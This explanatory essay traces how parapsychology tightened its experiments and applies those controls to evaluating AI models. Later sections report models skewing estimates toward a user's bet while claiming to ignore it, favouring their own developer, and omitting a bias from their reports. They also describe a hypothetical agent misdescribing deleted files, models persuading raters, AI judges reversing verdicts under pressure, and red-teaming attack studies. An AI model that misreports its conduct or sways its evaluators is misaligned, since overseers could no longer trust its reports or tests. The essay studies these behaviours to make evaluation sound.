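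Hyman also suspected that some researchers ran a few informal sessions and called them a study only if the results were good. Eight of the 42 studies had fewer than 20 sessions, and six of those eight were significant, which is more than expected even if telepathy is real. Robert Rosenthal, the psychologist who had studied expectancy effects, estimated the true hit rate in these studies at about 33 per cent. At that rate, a study of 20 sessions would reach significance about 19 per cent of the time, so eight studies should have produced one or two successes. Honorton disputed Hyman's statistics but accepted that successes were unusually common among the small studies.

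Unpublished failures could also have skewed the overall results. By a standard formula, 423 unreported studies with average results at chance would be needed to cancel out the 28. The formula favors proponents, because studies hidden because they failed would probably average below chance, so fewer would be needed. But the psychologist Susan Blackmore searched for unreported studies and found only 32, some of them unfinished. Of the 14 she considered sound, five were significant, a share not much lower than among the published studies.

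The two reviewers, Hyman and Honorton, also rated each study for flaws and checked whether flawed studies had better results. In some early studies, the receiver judged the same physical picture that the sender had handled, which might carry fingerprints or smudges. Later researchers gave the receiver a duplicate set. Both reviewers found no link between this kind of weak security and high scores, but they disagreed about whether poor randomisation had raised the scores.

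### The joint communiqué of 1986

After earlier rounds of replies, Hyman and Honorton wrote *A Joint Communiqué* (1986, reprinted in 2018). They agreed that the studies as a whole had produced above-chance results, and that selective reporting and multiple analysis could not reasonably explain this. They still disagreed about whether the results were evidence for psi. They agreed that the final verdict should wait for new experiments by a wider range of researchers and to stricter standards, which they specified.

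Under the first group of requirements, anyone who knew the target, including the sender and the sender's experimenter, had to stay away from the receiver and the receiver's experimenter until the judging was over. The researchers had to explain in the published report how they ensured this, presented the four pictures and recorded the ratings.

Researchers also had to describe and test their method for choosing targets at random. Hyman wanted them to compare each receiver's first choice with the target from someone else's session as well as with the correct target. If receivers tended to imagine water and a faulty random process picked seascapes too often, they would score above 25 per cent without telepathy. But they would also score above 25 per cent against the wrong targets, which would expose the fault.

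Researchers had to say in advance whether a study was exploratory or a serious test, and which results would count as success. They could use more than one measure if they set a stricter threshold for significance to compensate. For example, in a study of 20 sessions that counts only hits, nine hits are significant. A researcher who also wants the option of using the sum of the rankings must get ten. This is a small change, and it removes the temptation to pick a measure after seeing the results.

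More than a fifth of the 28 studies contained statistical errors, so the communiqué asked researchers to have someone else recheck their calculations. It also asked them to publish the target, the choice and the ranking for every session. The two men thought that a neutral body such as the US National Science Foundation should ideally sponsor a series of replications, under rules written jointly by successful experimenters and informed critics, but that this was probably not feasible at the time.

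### Automated sessions and the 1999 review

Honorton's laboratory in Princeton had meanwhile automated most of the experiment. A computer chose the target, controlled the video player that showed it to the sender, presented the four choices to the receiver and stored the ratings. This gave experimenters few chances to give away the target or record a response wrongly. Daryl Bem, a Cornell psychologist who also performed as a stage mind-reader, inspected the procedure in 1983 as one of several outside consultants and later wrote up the results with Honorton.

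Honorton's laboratory ran 11 automated studies. Ten of them produced 106 hits in 329 sessions, a rate of 32 per cent. The researchers analysed the other study, which had 25 sessions, separately. Chance alone would produce a result at least as high as that of the ten studies about once in 500 attempts. The result was close to Rosenthal's estimate for the older studies, so the effect did not disappear under better controls in these studies.

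Hyman (1994), in *Anomaly or Artifact?*, accepted that these experiments were better than earlier ones in parapsychology but considered the tests of their randomisation inadequate. He also doubted that they had repeated the earlier finding. Most of the successes came from video clips, which had a hit rate of about 37 per cent. The rate for still pictures, which most of the older studies had used, was only about 27 per cent.

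All 11 studies came from a single laboratory, although the communiqué had asked for a wider range. Milton and Wiseman (1999) combined 30 later studies that seven other laboratories had run under the same guidelines, and found no significant effect (p = 0.24).

Milton and Wiseman used the same method as Honorton, which converts each study's result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beats chance, and then adds up the scores. Working backwards from the totals gives an average z-score of about 1.25 per study in Honorton's review and about 0.13 in their later one. They concluded that the ganzfeld did not at present offer a replicable way of producing telepathy in the laboratory.

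Proponents disputed this, pointing out that some of the 30 studies had departed from the usual procedure, for instance by using music as the target, and that the method of combining the studies counted a small one as heavily as a large one. One later review pooled 59 studies done since the communiqué and calculated a hit rate of about 30 per cent, well above chance. Psi Encyclopedia's *Ganzfeld ESP* still describes the procedure as an effective way of producing ESP.

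Both sides can defend how they selected and weighted studies, but they made those choices after many of the results were public. Hyman had complained about the same freedom in the original experiments. The communiqué improved how researchers ran individual sessions but included no rule for deciding in advance which studies would count.

### Advice from magicians

Most ganzfeld receivers were ordinary volunteers with no reputation to protect. Testing someone who claims to bend metal requires different controls because the main danger is deliberate trickery, which magicians know more about than most scientists do.

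Wiseman, who had worked as a magician before he became a psychologist, turned this knowledge into a procedure in his 1992 thesis. The researcher first assesses how likely the claimant is to cheat, based on their skills, their motives and the people around them. The researcher then lists all the ways someone could fake the effect. Researchers tend to dismiss a method because it seems too simple or because the claimant has never used it before, and Wiseman treats both as mistakes that a good performer will exploit.

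The researcher chooses controls only after that. Some are barriers, which prevent a trick, and others are detectors, which reveal that one took place. A locked steel box is a barrier if the claimant can't open it. A wax seal can easily be broken, but it is a good detector if the claimant can't replace it. A detector works only if someone inspects it after the test and knows what it looked like intact beforehand.

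The researcher and the claimant then sign an agreement on the procedure. This stops the claimant from changing the conditions halfway through, as Shaw and Edwards did at the McDonnell Laboratory. It also makes it harder for the claimant to complain after failing that the conditions were unfair. Wiseman and Robert Morris, the professor of parapsychology at Edinburgh University, published a practical version in 1995 as *Guidelines for Testing Psychic Claimants*.

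The evidence that such advice works comes from individual cases. The McDonnell Laboratory is the clearest case, because a confession later revealed that the effects that vanished under stricter procedures had been tricks. Without the confession, a believer could have argued that the stricter conditions had unsettled a genuine psychic, and the data could not have disproved it.

Magicians can also give false reassurance, as one did about the videotape of Geller's die test. They may miss a trick they don't know, and finding a possible trick doesn't show that the claimant used it. Their advice is most useful before the test, when the researcher can still block each method they suggest.

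### Registering studies in advance

Magicians can't stop a researcher from trying six analyses and reporting the best one. Parapsychologists worried about this earlier than most scientists. In 1975 the Parapsychological Association's council adopted a policy against reporting only positive results. From 1976 to 1992 the *European Journal of Parapsychology* went further. Researchers could submit a study's plan before they had any data, and the editors would decide whether to publish based on the plan, so a failed experiment was as publishable as a successful one. No psychology journal had a comparable scheme until 2013.

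In 2019, Wiseman, Caroline Watt and Diana Kornbrot compared the journal's registered studies with its unregistered ones. In the registered studies, 8.4 per cent of the results were significant, compared with 28.4 per cent in the unregistered ones.

Watt and Jim Kennedy opened a public study registry at Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit in 2012. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers must first say whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory. The plan for a confirmatory study must state the hypotheses, statistical tests, rules for excluding data and criteria for success. The administrators check plans for gaps and ambiguities, and almost every plan has needed revision. They then post the plan on a public website, where the researcher can't change or withdraw it after testing begins.

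By November 2025 the registry held 53 confirmatory studies, of which 38 had posted results. Their plans contained 100 hypotheses, and the data supported 16. In unregistered studies from the same journals over the same period, the data supported 95 of 204, or 46.6 per cent. Wiseman and Watt also cite comparisons from psychology, where registration has not always made a difference.

| Studies compared | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
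|---|---|---|
| Parapsychology, journal accepts the plan before the data exist | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology, Koestler registry with review of plans | 16% | 46.6% |
| Psychology, journal accepts the plan before the data exist | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, registries with little review | about 68% | about 68% |

The last row suggests that filing a plan achieves little unless someone reads it critically. A vague plan leaves a researcher nearly as free as no plan. Researchers also depart from clear plans. In about a third of registered clinical trials, the main outcome in the published article differs from the one in the registry.

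These comparisons don't prove that registration caused the difference, because researchers chose whether to register. Those who did may have been more careful about other things, or less convinced that psi exists. The Koestler analysis was itself exploratory. Watt runs the registry, and she and Wiseman did the coding, presumably knowing which studies were registered. Still, a gap of 30 percentage points is large, and it is consistent with what happened at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* decades earlier.

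If all 100 hypotheses were false and independent, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking true, luck would produce a success rate of 16 per cent or more less than once in 10,000 attempts. But hypotheses from the same experiment are often related, so successes tend to come in groups. Eight of the confirmatory studies had not yet returned results, and researchers had discontinued another five. Registration also doesn't prevent subjects from glimpsing a target or correct a poor random process. Wiseman and Watt therefore don't treat the 16 per cent as either evidence for psi or a measure of how often luck produces apparent successes.

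### A sceptic and a proponent in the same laboratory

Parapsychologists noticed that some researchers kept getting positive results while others, apparently using the same methods, got none. Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* suggests that who leads a psi experiment may be the best single predictor of its outcome. A sceptic would suspect that the successful researchers were careless, while a proponent would suspect that sceptical researchers were making their subjects perform worse.

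Wiseman and Marilyn Schlitz, a proponent, had both tested whether people can sense that someone is staring at them from another room. Schlitz had found an effect and Wiseman had not, so they worked together to try to find out why. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* reports the first of their joint experiments, which they ran at Wiseman's university in October 1995.

Each of them tested 16 people, mostly psychology students. The experimenter attached electrodes to the participant's fingers to measure skin resistance, a sign of arousal, and walked to a room 20 metres away with a one-way video link. There were 32 periods of 30 seconds. The experimenter watched the participant on the screen in half of them, and looked away and thought about something else in the other half.

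A colleague had prepared lists that put the two kinds of period in random order, balanced so that a gradual change in skin resistance during the session wouldn't look like an effect. The experimenter picked a list only after leaving the participant. At the end of each day, each experimenter copied both sets of data, so neither could later drop an inconvenient participant or easily alter the figures.

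Schlitz's participants were significantly more aroused when she was staring at them (p = 0.04), and Wiseman's were not (p = 0.64). The two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.17), so the result is weaker confirmation of the experimenters' different track records than people often suggest. Even if nobody can sense a stare, at least one of two such tests will reach significance about 10 per cent of the time. Most participants also went to whichever experimenter was free, rather than being assigned at random.

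For the second experiment, they moved to Schlitz's institute in California and tested 35 people each. Again, only Schlitz's group produced a significant result. *Experimenter as Participant* (Roe, 2016), a review by a parapsychologist, reports that this time her participants were calmer when she stared at them. Arousal had counted as a success in the first experiment, so a change in either direction could be taken as support for the theory.

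The third experiment, with 100 people, separated the two jobs each experimenter had been doing. One experimenter greeted and briefed the participant, and either the same experimenter or the other one did the staring. The greeter did not yet know who would stare. If Schlitz's success came from putting people at ease, it should have depended on who did the greeting, and if it came from some power of her own, it should have depended on who did the staring. There was no effect in any of the four combinations of greeter and starer, so neither made a difference.

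*Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues) leaves two explanations open. Something about the third experiment may have disrupted a real ability, or the first two results may have come from luck or a subtle flaw. Both experimenters said they had become less motivated by then. A proponent can cite this as the disruption, but nobody measured their motivation or predicted its effect.

The Psi Encyclopedia suggests that experimenters may unconsciously use psychic powers on their own experiments. On this view, Wiseman's negative influence could have cancelled out Schlitz's positive one in their third experiment, because Wiseman was involved in more of the sessions. Proponents also cite a 1953 experiment in which Donald West and G. W. Fisk posted sealed packs of cards to 20 people, who tried to guess the order of the cards. People scored above chance on the packs Fisk had prepared but not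 on West's, although neither man had much contact with them.

Roe, who believes the evidence for psi is good, warns against this argument. If an experimenter's mind can affect any experiment, even one in another laboratory, no result could count against the theory. Roe would first see how far ordinary social influence can explain the differences.

The joint experiments didn't explain why Schlitz and Wiseman had got different results, because the difference disappeared before they could study it. But they did rule out many of the usual excuses, since both sides had agreed on the equipment, choice of participants and analysis beforehand.

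### The Transparent Psi Project

In 2011 Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. His methods were normal for psychology. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) recounts how this raised the question of whether, if precognition is impossible, Bem had unwittingly shown that something was badly wrong with how psychologists do experiments.

In Bem's first experiment, people saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after the guess. When the picture was erotic, people guessed right in 53.1 per cent of 1,560 trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They did no better than chance with the other pictures.

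In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe how they tried to settle disagreements before collecting data, because many replications would have left the two sides arguing about each other's competence. They recruited a panel of 29 experts, of whom 15 accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 rejected it, and Bem himself took part. After two rounds of comments, the panel agreed that the design was sound and secure against biased research practices. It also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome, so nobody could reinterpret the result after seeing it. The process took about nine months, which the team thinks is probably too long for an ordinary study.

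The team then tried to make every later step visible. The experiment ran on a central server that participants reached through a web browser, so a laboratory could not alter the software. The server sent each batch of results straight to GitHub, a public website that keeps every earlier version of a file. If someone had deleted a bad session or changed a guess, the history would have shown it. The team released the data about five participants at a time and disguised the times, so that nobody could match answers to participants.

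Before testing anyone, each experimenter had to film a practice session with mock participants, and the project's leaders reviewed it against a checklist. A pilot study with 184 people exposed unclear instructions and software faults. Three outside auditors examined the software, the data and the training videos, and published their own reports.

A team that can see results as they come in may stop the study when they look favorable. The plan therefore allowed the team to decide whether to stop only at five fixed points, the first after 37,836 erotic trials. Four statistical tests all had to agree before the team could declare a result for either side.

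They agreed at the first point. Across ten laboratories, 2,115 participants had guessed right 49.89 per cent of the time, about 40 fewer correct guesses than the 18,918 expected by chance. At Bem's rate, the participants would have made about 1,160 more than expected. By one of the planned calculations, the data were 72 times more probable if people performed at chance than if they could do better.

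The audit found some weaknesses. A default setting had made the server overwrite its record of who logged in, and nobody noticed until the end, despite a panel of 29 experts and a long list of safeguards. Two of the three auditors worked at a university that was also one of the test sites. The auditors did not consider any of the faults serious, and the public data history makes undetected tampering unlikely.

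Kekecs and colleagues say that their result does not disprove ESP. Their design was very likely to detect a true rate of 51 per cent, but if the rate were 50.2 per cent or lower, they would conclude more than half the time that there was no effect. Proponents could also blame the experimenters, because most of the laboratory leaders had little belief in the paranormal, but the team found that participants did no better with experimenters who believed. It also found no sign that a gifted minority was cancelling out an unlucky one, though 18 erotic trials per participant were hardly enough to identify gifted individuals. It is hard to avoid the team's narrower conclusion that Bem's original result was probably an artefact and that this experiment is unlikely to produce evidence of ESP even if ESP exists.

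Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues used the same procedures online with 26,483 people in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025). They added a control that Bem's experiment lacked, in which a random generator made the guesses instead of a person. If the software had favoured one answer, the generator would also have scored above or below 50 per cent, but it stayed at chance throughout.

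The team's first study again found no precognition. But in one condition people guessed right only 49.48 per cent of the time, which looked like a small effect in the wrong direction. The team registered a second study to test this, with more than three times as many trials, and found the effect again, at 49.65 per cent (p = 0.013). By the usual standards this was a success, since a registered experiment had confirmed its prediction. The effect did not recur in a third study with 217,800 erotic trials, where the rate was 50.07 per cent.

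Walleczek and colleagues have not identified the cause of the second result. They consider a statistical fluke or some other methodological fault more plausible than psi, but they do not rule psi out. If they had stopped after the second study, parapsychologists could have cited it as a large, registered and fully public confirmation of an effect that the next study did not find.

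## Designing a test whose verdict does not depend on a persuaded evaluator

Parapsychologists tightened their experiments so that readers could trust a result without having to trust the people who obtained it. AI evaluators can likewise aim to design tests that give the right verdict even if the model has persuaded some of the people who talked to it. Many of parapsychology's controls help with this, but they work differently with an AI model than with a psychic claimant.

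### How a model differs from a psychic claimant

An evaluator can start a model from the same state as often as necessary and change one sentence of the prompt between runs, which isn't possible with a human subject who remembers earlier trials. Comparing the runs can reveal influences that no single transcript would show. All the runs share the model's tendencies and faults, though, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence. The model behind a product name can also change during a test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used software that checked the version identifier returned with every answer and stopped if it didn't match the plan.

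The words an evaluator reads to judge a model can also sway that judgement. For example, a transcript may contain an argument for a lenient verdict in the same paragraph as the behaviour under test.

The model may also have had access to the protocol. Training data can include public test plans and discussions of them, and some models can search the web. Parapsychologists could publish a plan early with little risk, but a public plan for an AI test might reveal to the model which behaviour passes.

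Finally, a model's abilities are often real. If a strict telepathy experiment finds nothing, researchers can go on assuming that telepathy doesn't exist and lose little if they are wrong. Evaluators who find no sign that a model can help make a weapon can't safely assume that it lacks the ability, because they may have used poor prompts or given it too little time. Stricter conditions may also take away something the model needed, so an ability that vanishes under them is weaker evidence of trickery than the vanished effects at the McDonnell Laboratory were. Neither belief nor disbelief is a safe default, so a team has to decide in advance what an inconclusive result will mean. For a dangerous ability, a sensible rule is that an inconclusive result doesn't clear the model.

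| Control in parapsychology | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every trial and storing a copy out of the experimenter's reach | Fully | Software can log every message and action and send copies elsewhere |
| Marking test objects permanently | Fully | Version identifiers do the same job |
| Having different people handle the subject and judge the results | Fully | Raters can work from transcripts |
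| Filing the plan in advance | Partly | The plan should stay private until the test is over |
| Removing cues from transcripts | Partly | Names are easy to remove, but style may still identify the model, and its arguments may be part of the evidence |
| Using decoys and a known chance rate | Partly | Other models' transcripts can act as decoys, but no formula gives the failure rate of a safe model |
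| Taking advice from magicians | Partly | People who build and attack models know many tricks, but new models may find others |
| Having another laboratory repeat the experiment | Partly | Reruns are easy, but a team that copies the original prompts also copies their faults |
| Agreeing the procedure with the claimant | Not at all | A model's consent doesn't stop it from behaving differently later, and asking for it reveals the test |
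| Assuming there is no ability until a strict test finds one | Not at all | Many abilities are real, and missing one can be dangerous |

### Fix the question and the pass mark

A team should first write down the question it wants to answer and which result would count as a pass. "Does this agent exceed the user's permissions in more than 2 per cent of these 1,000 tasks?" is a much better question than "Is this agent safe?", which is too vague to test. The team also needs to define what counts as exceeding permissions.

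*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether a test's developers committed to its scope, claims and methods before building it. Either a public plan or a timestamped equivalent is acceptable, but the timestamped version is better if the model might read the plan. A team can deposit the plan with an outside body or publish only its hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited a word. It can release the full plan afterwards.

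Preregistration matters even more in AI testing than in psychology because trying another version of a test takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of whether language models are prone to anchoring, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other reasonable choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models from different developers that happened to agree and presented them as a check on the result.

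Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for handling refusals and garbled answers. They should also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A team that tries 15 prompts and registers the one with the best result has technically preregistered its test but lost much of the benefit of doing so.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter version, in which researchers finalise their method on existing models and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on tasks with known answers. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as AI-generated or not, when presumably none were. When a combination of prompt and settings produced a false result on one model, the result did not recur on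 the next model about 73 per cent of the time. In the part of the study they had preregistered themselves, six of seven false results did not recur.

Evaluation teams are well placed to register a test in advance, since they usually know that another model is coming. But prompts written for an old model may not bring out everything a new one can do, so a team can add an exploratory stage after the registered test. A dangerous ability found at this stage should count against the model, but finding none shouldn't overturn a failure on the registered test.

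### Fix the instructions as well

Red-teamers usually work from written instructions, which can affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods. The instructions ranged in length from a single line to several hundred words, and in scope from one specific risk to any harmful behaviour.

Feffer and colleagues then simulated the effect of these differences. They took five real sets of instructions written for human red-teamers and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried each attack on five target models. After the researchers discarded faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts remained.

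| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Included examples of the harmful behaviour | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defined what counted as harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The kind of harm the instructions named affected the attacks' success nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. More specific instructions could also make attacks less successful. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-defended targets, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent did when they named something more specific.

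No people took part in these simulations, so human red-teamers may react differently. One AI judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and the figures for examples and definitions depend on just five original texts, which differed in other ways too. Still, evaluators can, with little effort, write the instructions in advance, use the same ones for every model in a comparison and publish them with the results. As Feffer and colleagues note, an exercise can't show the absence of harms that nobody told the testers to look for.

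### Separate the people who talk from the people who judge

Raters who have not conversed with the model should decide whether it passes, using complete records from the evaluators who have. Those evaluators can suggest where to look, but if they choose every transcript the raters see, their opinion of the model will affect the result. The raters should therefore get a random sample and score any transcripts the evaluators nominate as a separate group.

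Raters should also reach a verdict before they read the model's explanation of what it did. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. The researchers had told them the model was usually right. After checking, participants were on average more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong.

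The participants got 73 to 74 per cent of the answers right, while GPT-4 alone got 75 per cent. Some said they had accepted the model's answer because they found nothing that contradicted it. They were not experts, and a specialist might have known where to find a contradiction. But they had all recorded an opinion before seeing the model's answer, so noting a first impression is probably not enough protection. Raters should finish their investigation and submit a verdict before they see the model's answer.

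### Strip the transcripts

Before the raters start, someone else should remove the model's name, its developer's name and anything else that identifies it. Asking raters to ignore this information is less reliable, as an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026) shows. The researchers gave AI agents a file of questions with four answers each and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them at random with the names of four different models, so a fair grader would have chosen each name about 25 per cent of the time.

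Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex both favoured the names of more capable models. They also showed a weaker preference for their own developer's models, though Codex did so on only one of the two sets of questions. Neither agent mentioned the labels in its report to the user. The researchers then told the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, which removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

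The model's descriptions of its own conduct are harder to remove. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and reports that it has "cleared out obsolete duplicates". The raters should see the user's request, the command and the contents of the deleted files, but not the report. If the team is testing honesty, the raters also need the report, but they should first work out what happened to the files and then compare the report with their findings.

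Stripping can also make a model look worse than it was, for example if its explanation mentions a permission that the raters overlooked. To address this, the team can show raters the explanation after they submit their verdicts and ask for a second verdict. If a rater changes a verdict, someone can check whether the explanation pointed to a fact in the record or merely sounded reasonable. The team must decide beforehand which verdict will count.

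### Mix in other models

Raters should judge the tested model's transcripts alongside transcripts from other models, in random order and without knowing which model is under test. The comparison will show whether a rater is lenient with every model. For example, a 90 per cent pass rate for the new model is not a good result if raters also pass 88 per cent of the transcripts from a model that researchers deliberately trained to exceed its permissions.

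The comparison works only if the transcripts cover similar tasks and look alike. At the end, the team can ask raters to guess which model wrote each transcript. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the team should say so in its report.

### Give raters two advisers or none

Some transcripts are too technical for raters to judge without help. One option is a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

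Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 after). But when people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent still had the right answer at the end. An evaluator who has correctly identified a failure is in much the same position when the model explains it away.

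Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

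This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group started 10 points behind and finished only 9 points ahead. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the final gap could easily be due to chance. Debate may be better than a single adviser, but 58 per cent accuracy is far too low for a safety verdict when guessing would give 50 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several people's judgements. When they weighted separate votes by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. Raters should therefore submit their verdicts separately, at least before they talk to each other.

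### Keep the tested model out of the analysis

A model that helps analyse its own test could bias the result without anyone noticing. In its main experiment, *Value Leakage* asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

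The models' reasoning did not reliably show when the bet was influencing their answers. In one run, a figure below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, wrote that it would ignore the bet, and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Along the way, it called 48 million its honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed". Qwen and Gemini models more often stated that they were aiming for a figure that would help the good cause.

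Part of the effect may come from the models obliging a user who had hinted at the answer they wanted, but this explanation fits another experiment less well. In that experiment, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid one at another company asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

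A third experiment shows why the order of steps matters. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to choose between two leisure activities at random and gave it a tool that returned the exact time. It often checked the time before making up a rule, such as an even final digit meaning the first activity, instead of setting the rule first, and it still tended to choose the activity it preferred. The bias was much smaller with a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for choosing a rule. People who pick an analysis after seeing the data can make the same mistake.

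None of these models was analysing a safety test of itself, so the size of the bias in that case is unknown. A team can avoid the risk by doing the analysis with scripts that its staff understand, or with a model from another developer. It should also try the analysis on made-up data with a known answer before the real data arrive. If only the tested model is good enough for some part of the work, the team should limit it to jobs that another program or a person can check completely.

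### Log every change and have a second team repeat the test

Test plans usually change during testing because software fails, models return blank answers, or someone notices that a question is ambiguous. The team should record each change, the reason for it, who made it and whether that person had seen any results. It should also report what the verdict would have been under the original plan.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table disclosing a change to its scoring rule. The researchers had planned to exclude empty answers, but in the final analysis they gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4, above the hypothesis threshold of 0.5. The table shows that under the original rule only five of the six models would have met the criterion, with GPT-5.2 falling short at p = 0.08. A reader may agree that an empty answer is a serious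 omission and still see that the change affected the result.

A second team should then repeat the test from the written plan, without knowing the first team's verdict. Rescoring the original transcripts would show whether the raters agree, but not whether the transcripts are typical. The team should therefore also run the model again, and try some of its own prompts and instructions in case the originals missed something. A small organisation may not be able to do this for every test. It could rescore a random sample of routine tests and save full repetitions for verdicts that would lead to releasing a model or removing a safeguard.

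### A worked example

Suppose an agent has completed several thousand office tasks, and an automatic filter has flagged runs in which the agent may have exceeded its permissions. The team picks 120 flagged runs at random and gives 60 to evaluators who have worked with the model for a month and 60 to unexposed raters. A run passes if the rater finds no real breach. The team has decided in advance to count the unexposed raters' verdicts and to hold back the model if fewer than 70 per cent of the flagged runs pass.

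The exposed evaluators pass 45 of their 60 runs (75 per cent) and the unexposed raters pass 33 of theirs (55 per cent). To see whether luck could explain the 20-point gap, treat the two groups as independent and start with the overall pass rate, which is 78 out of 120, or 0.65. If there were no real difference between the groups, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.087

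Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z = 0.20/0.087, or about 2.3. If there were no true gap, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points.

The team therefore has fairly good evidence that the two groups judge differently, but it doesn't know which group is right. The exposed evaluators may have become too lenient, or the unexposed raters may have mistaken normal behaviour for a breach because they don't know the software. The team can find out which group makes more mistakes if each group's 60 runs include some with known breaches and some harmless ones that look suspicious, without the raters knowing which they are.

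The result also doesn't prove that contact with the model caused the gap. The team randomly assigned the runs but not the people, and those who chose to spend a month with the model may have been more lenient from the start. To test the cause, the team would have to randomly assign people to exposure, or at least compare their ratings before and after exposure.

The calculation also assumes that the ratings are independent. Suppose six people in each group rated ten runs each, and ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.1 because some raters were stricter than others. The variance would then be 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1) and z would fall to about 1.7, which is no longer significant by the usual standard. With only one rater in each group, the team couldn't separate the effect of exposure from the difference between two individuals. It's better to have many raters judge a few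 runs each than to have a few raters judge many.

If both groups had rated the same 60 runs, the team would need a different test, one that uses only the runs on which the groups disagreed. For example, if the exposed group alone passed 14 runs and the unexposed group alone passed 2, z would be (14 − 2)/√(14 + 2), or 3.0. If those numbers were 24 and 12, the gap in pass rates would still be 20 percentage points, but z would be only 2.0.

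Even if the gap isn't significant, the groups could still differ. With 60 runs each, this test would detect a true difference between 75 and 55 per cent only about 63 per cent of the time. The team would need almost 90 runs per group to raise that to 80 per cent.

Despite this uncertainty, the model still fails under the team's rule, because only 55 per cent of the unexposed raters' runs passed. If the team had decided whose ratings counted after seeing both results, the people who liked the model could have made a reasonable case for using their own ratings.

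### Why AI judges are no full answer

AI judges are open to persuasion too, although they can read thousands of transcripts without getting tired or spending a month with the model first. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question, the judges changed only 2 of 200 decisions. When the researchers argued for the rejected answer, the judges reversed their decisions 49 per cent of the time. The most effective challenge was telling the judges that experts disagreed, which led to reversals 74 per cent of the time.

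Where human preferences were available, 64 per cent of these reversals moved away from them. The judges had reported high confidence throughout, so their confidence could not be used to predict the reversals. In a second version, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first decision. Reversals fell to 19.4 per cent, and the judges didn't move towards the answer being argued for overall, so the challenges seem to have unsettled the judges more than they persuaded them of a particular answer.

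*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, found similar problems in nine models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scripted challenges changed 25 to 71 per cent of their verdicts, and another AI that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62 to 91 per cent. Of the verdicts this AI changed, 70 per cent moved away from the right answer. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and didn't test people in the same way, so the study can't show whether human raters would have done better.

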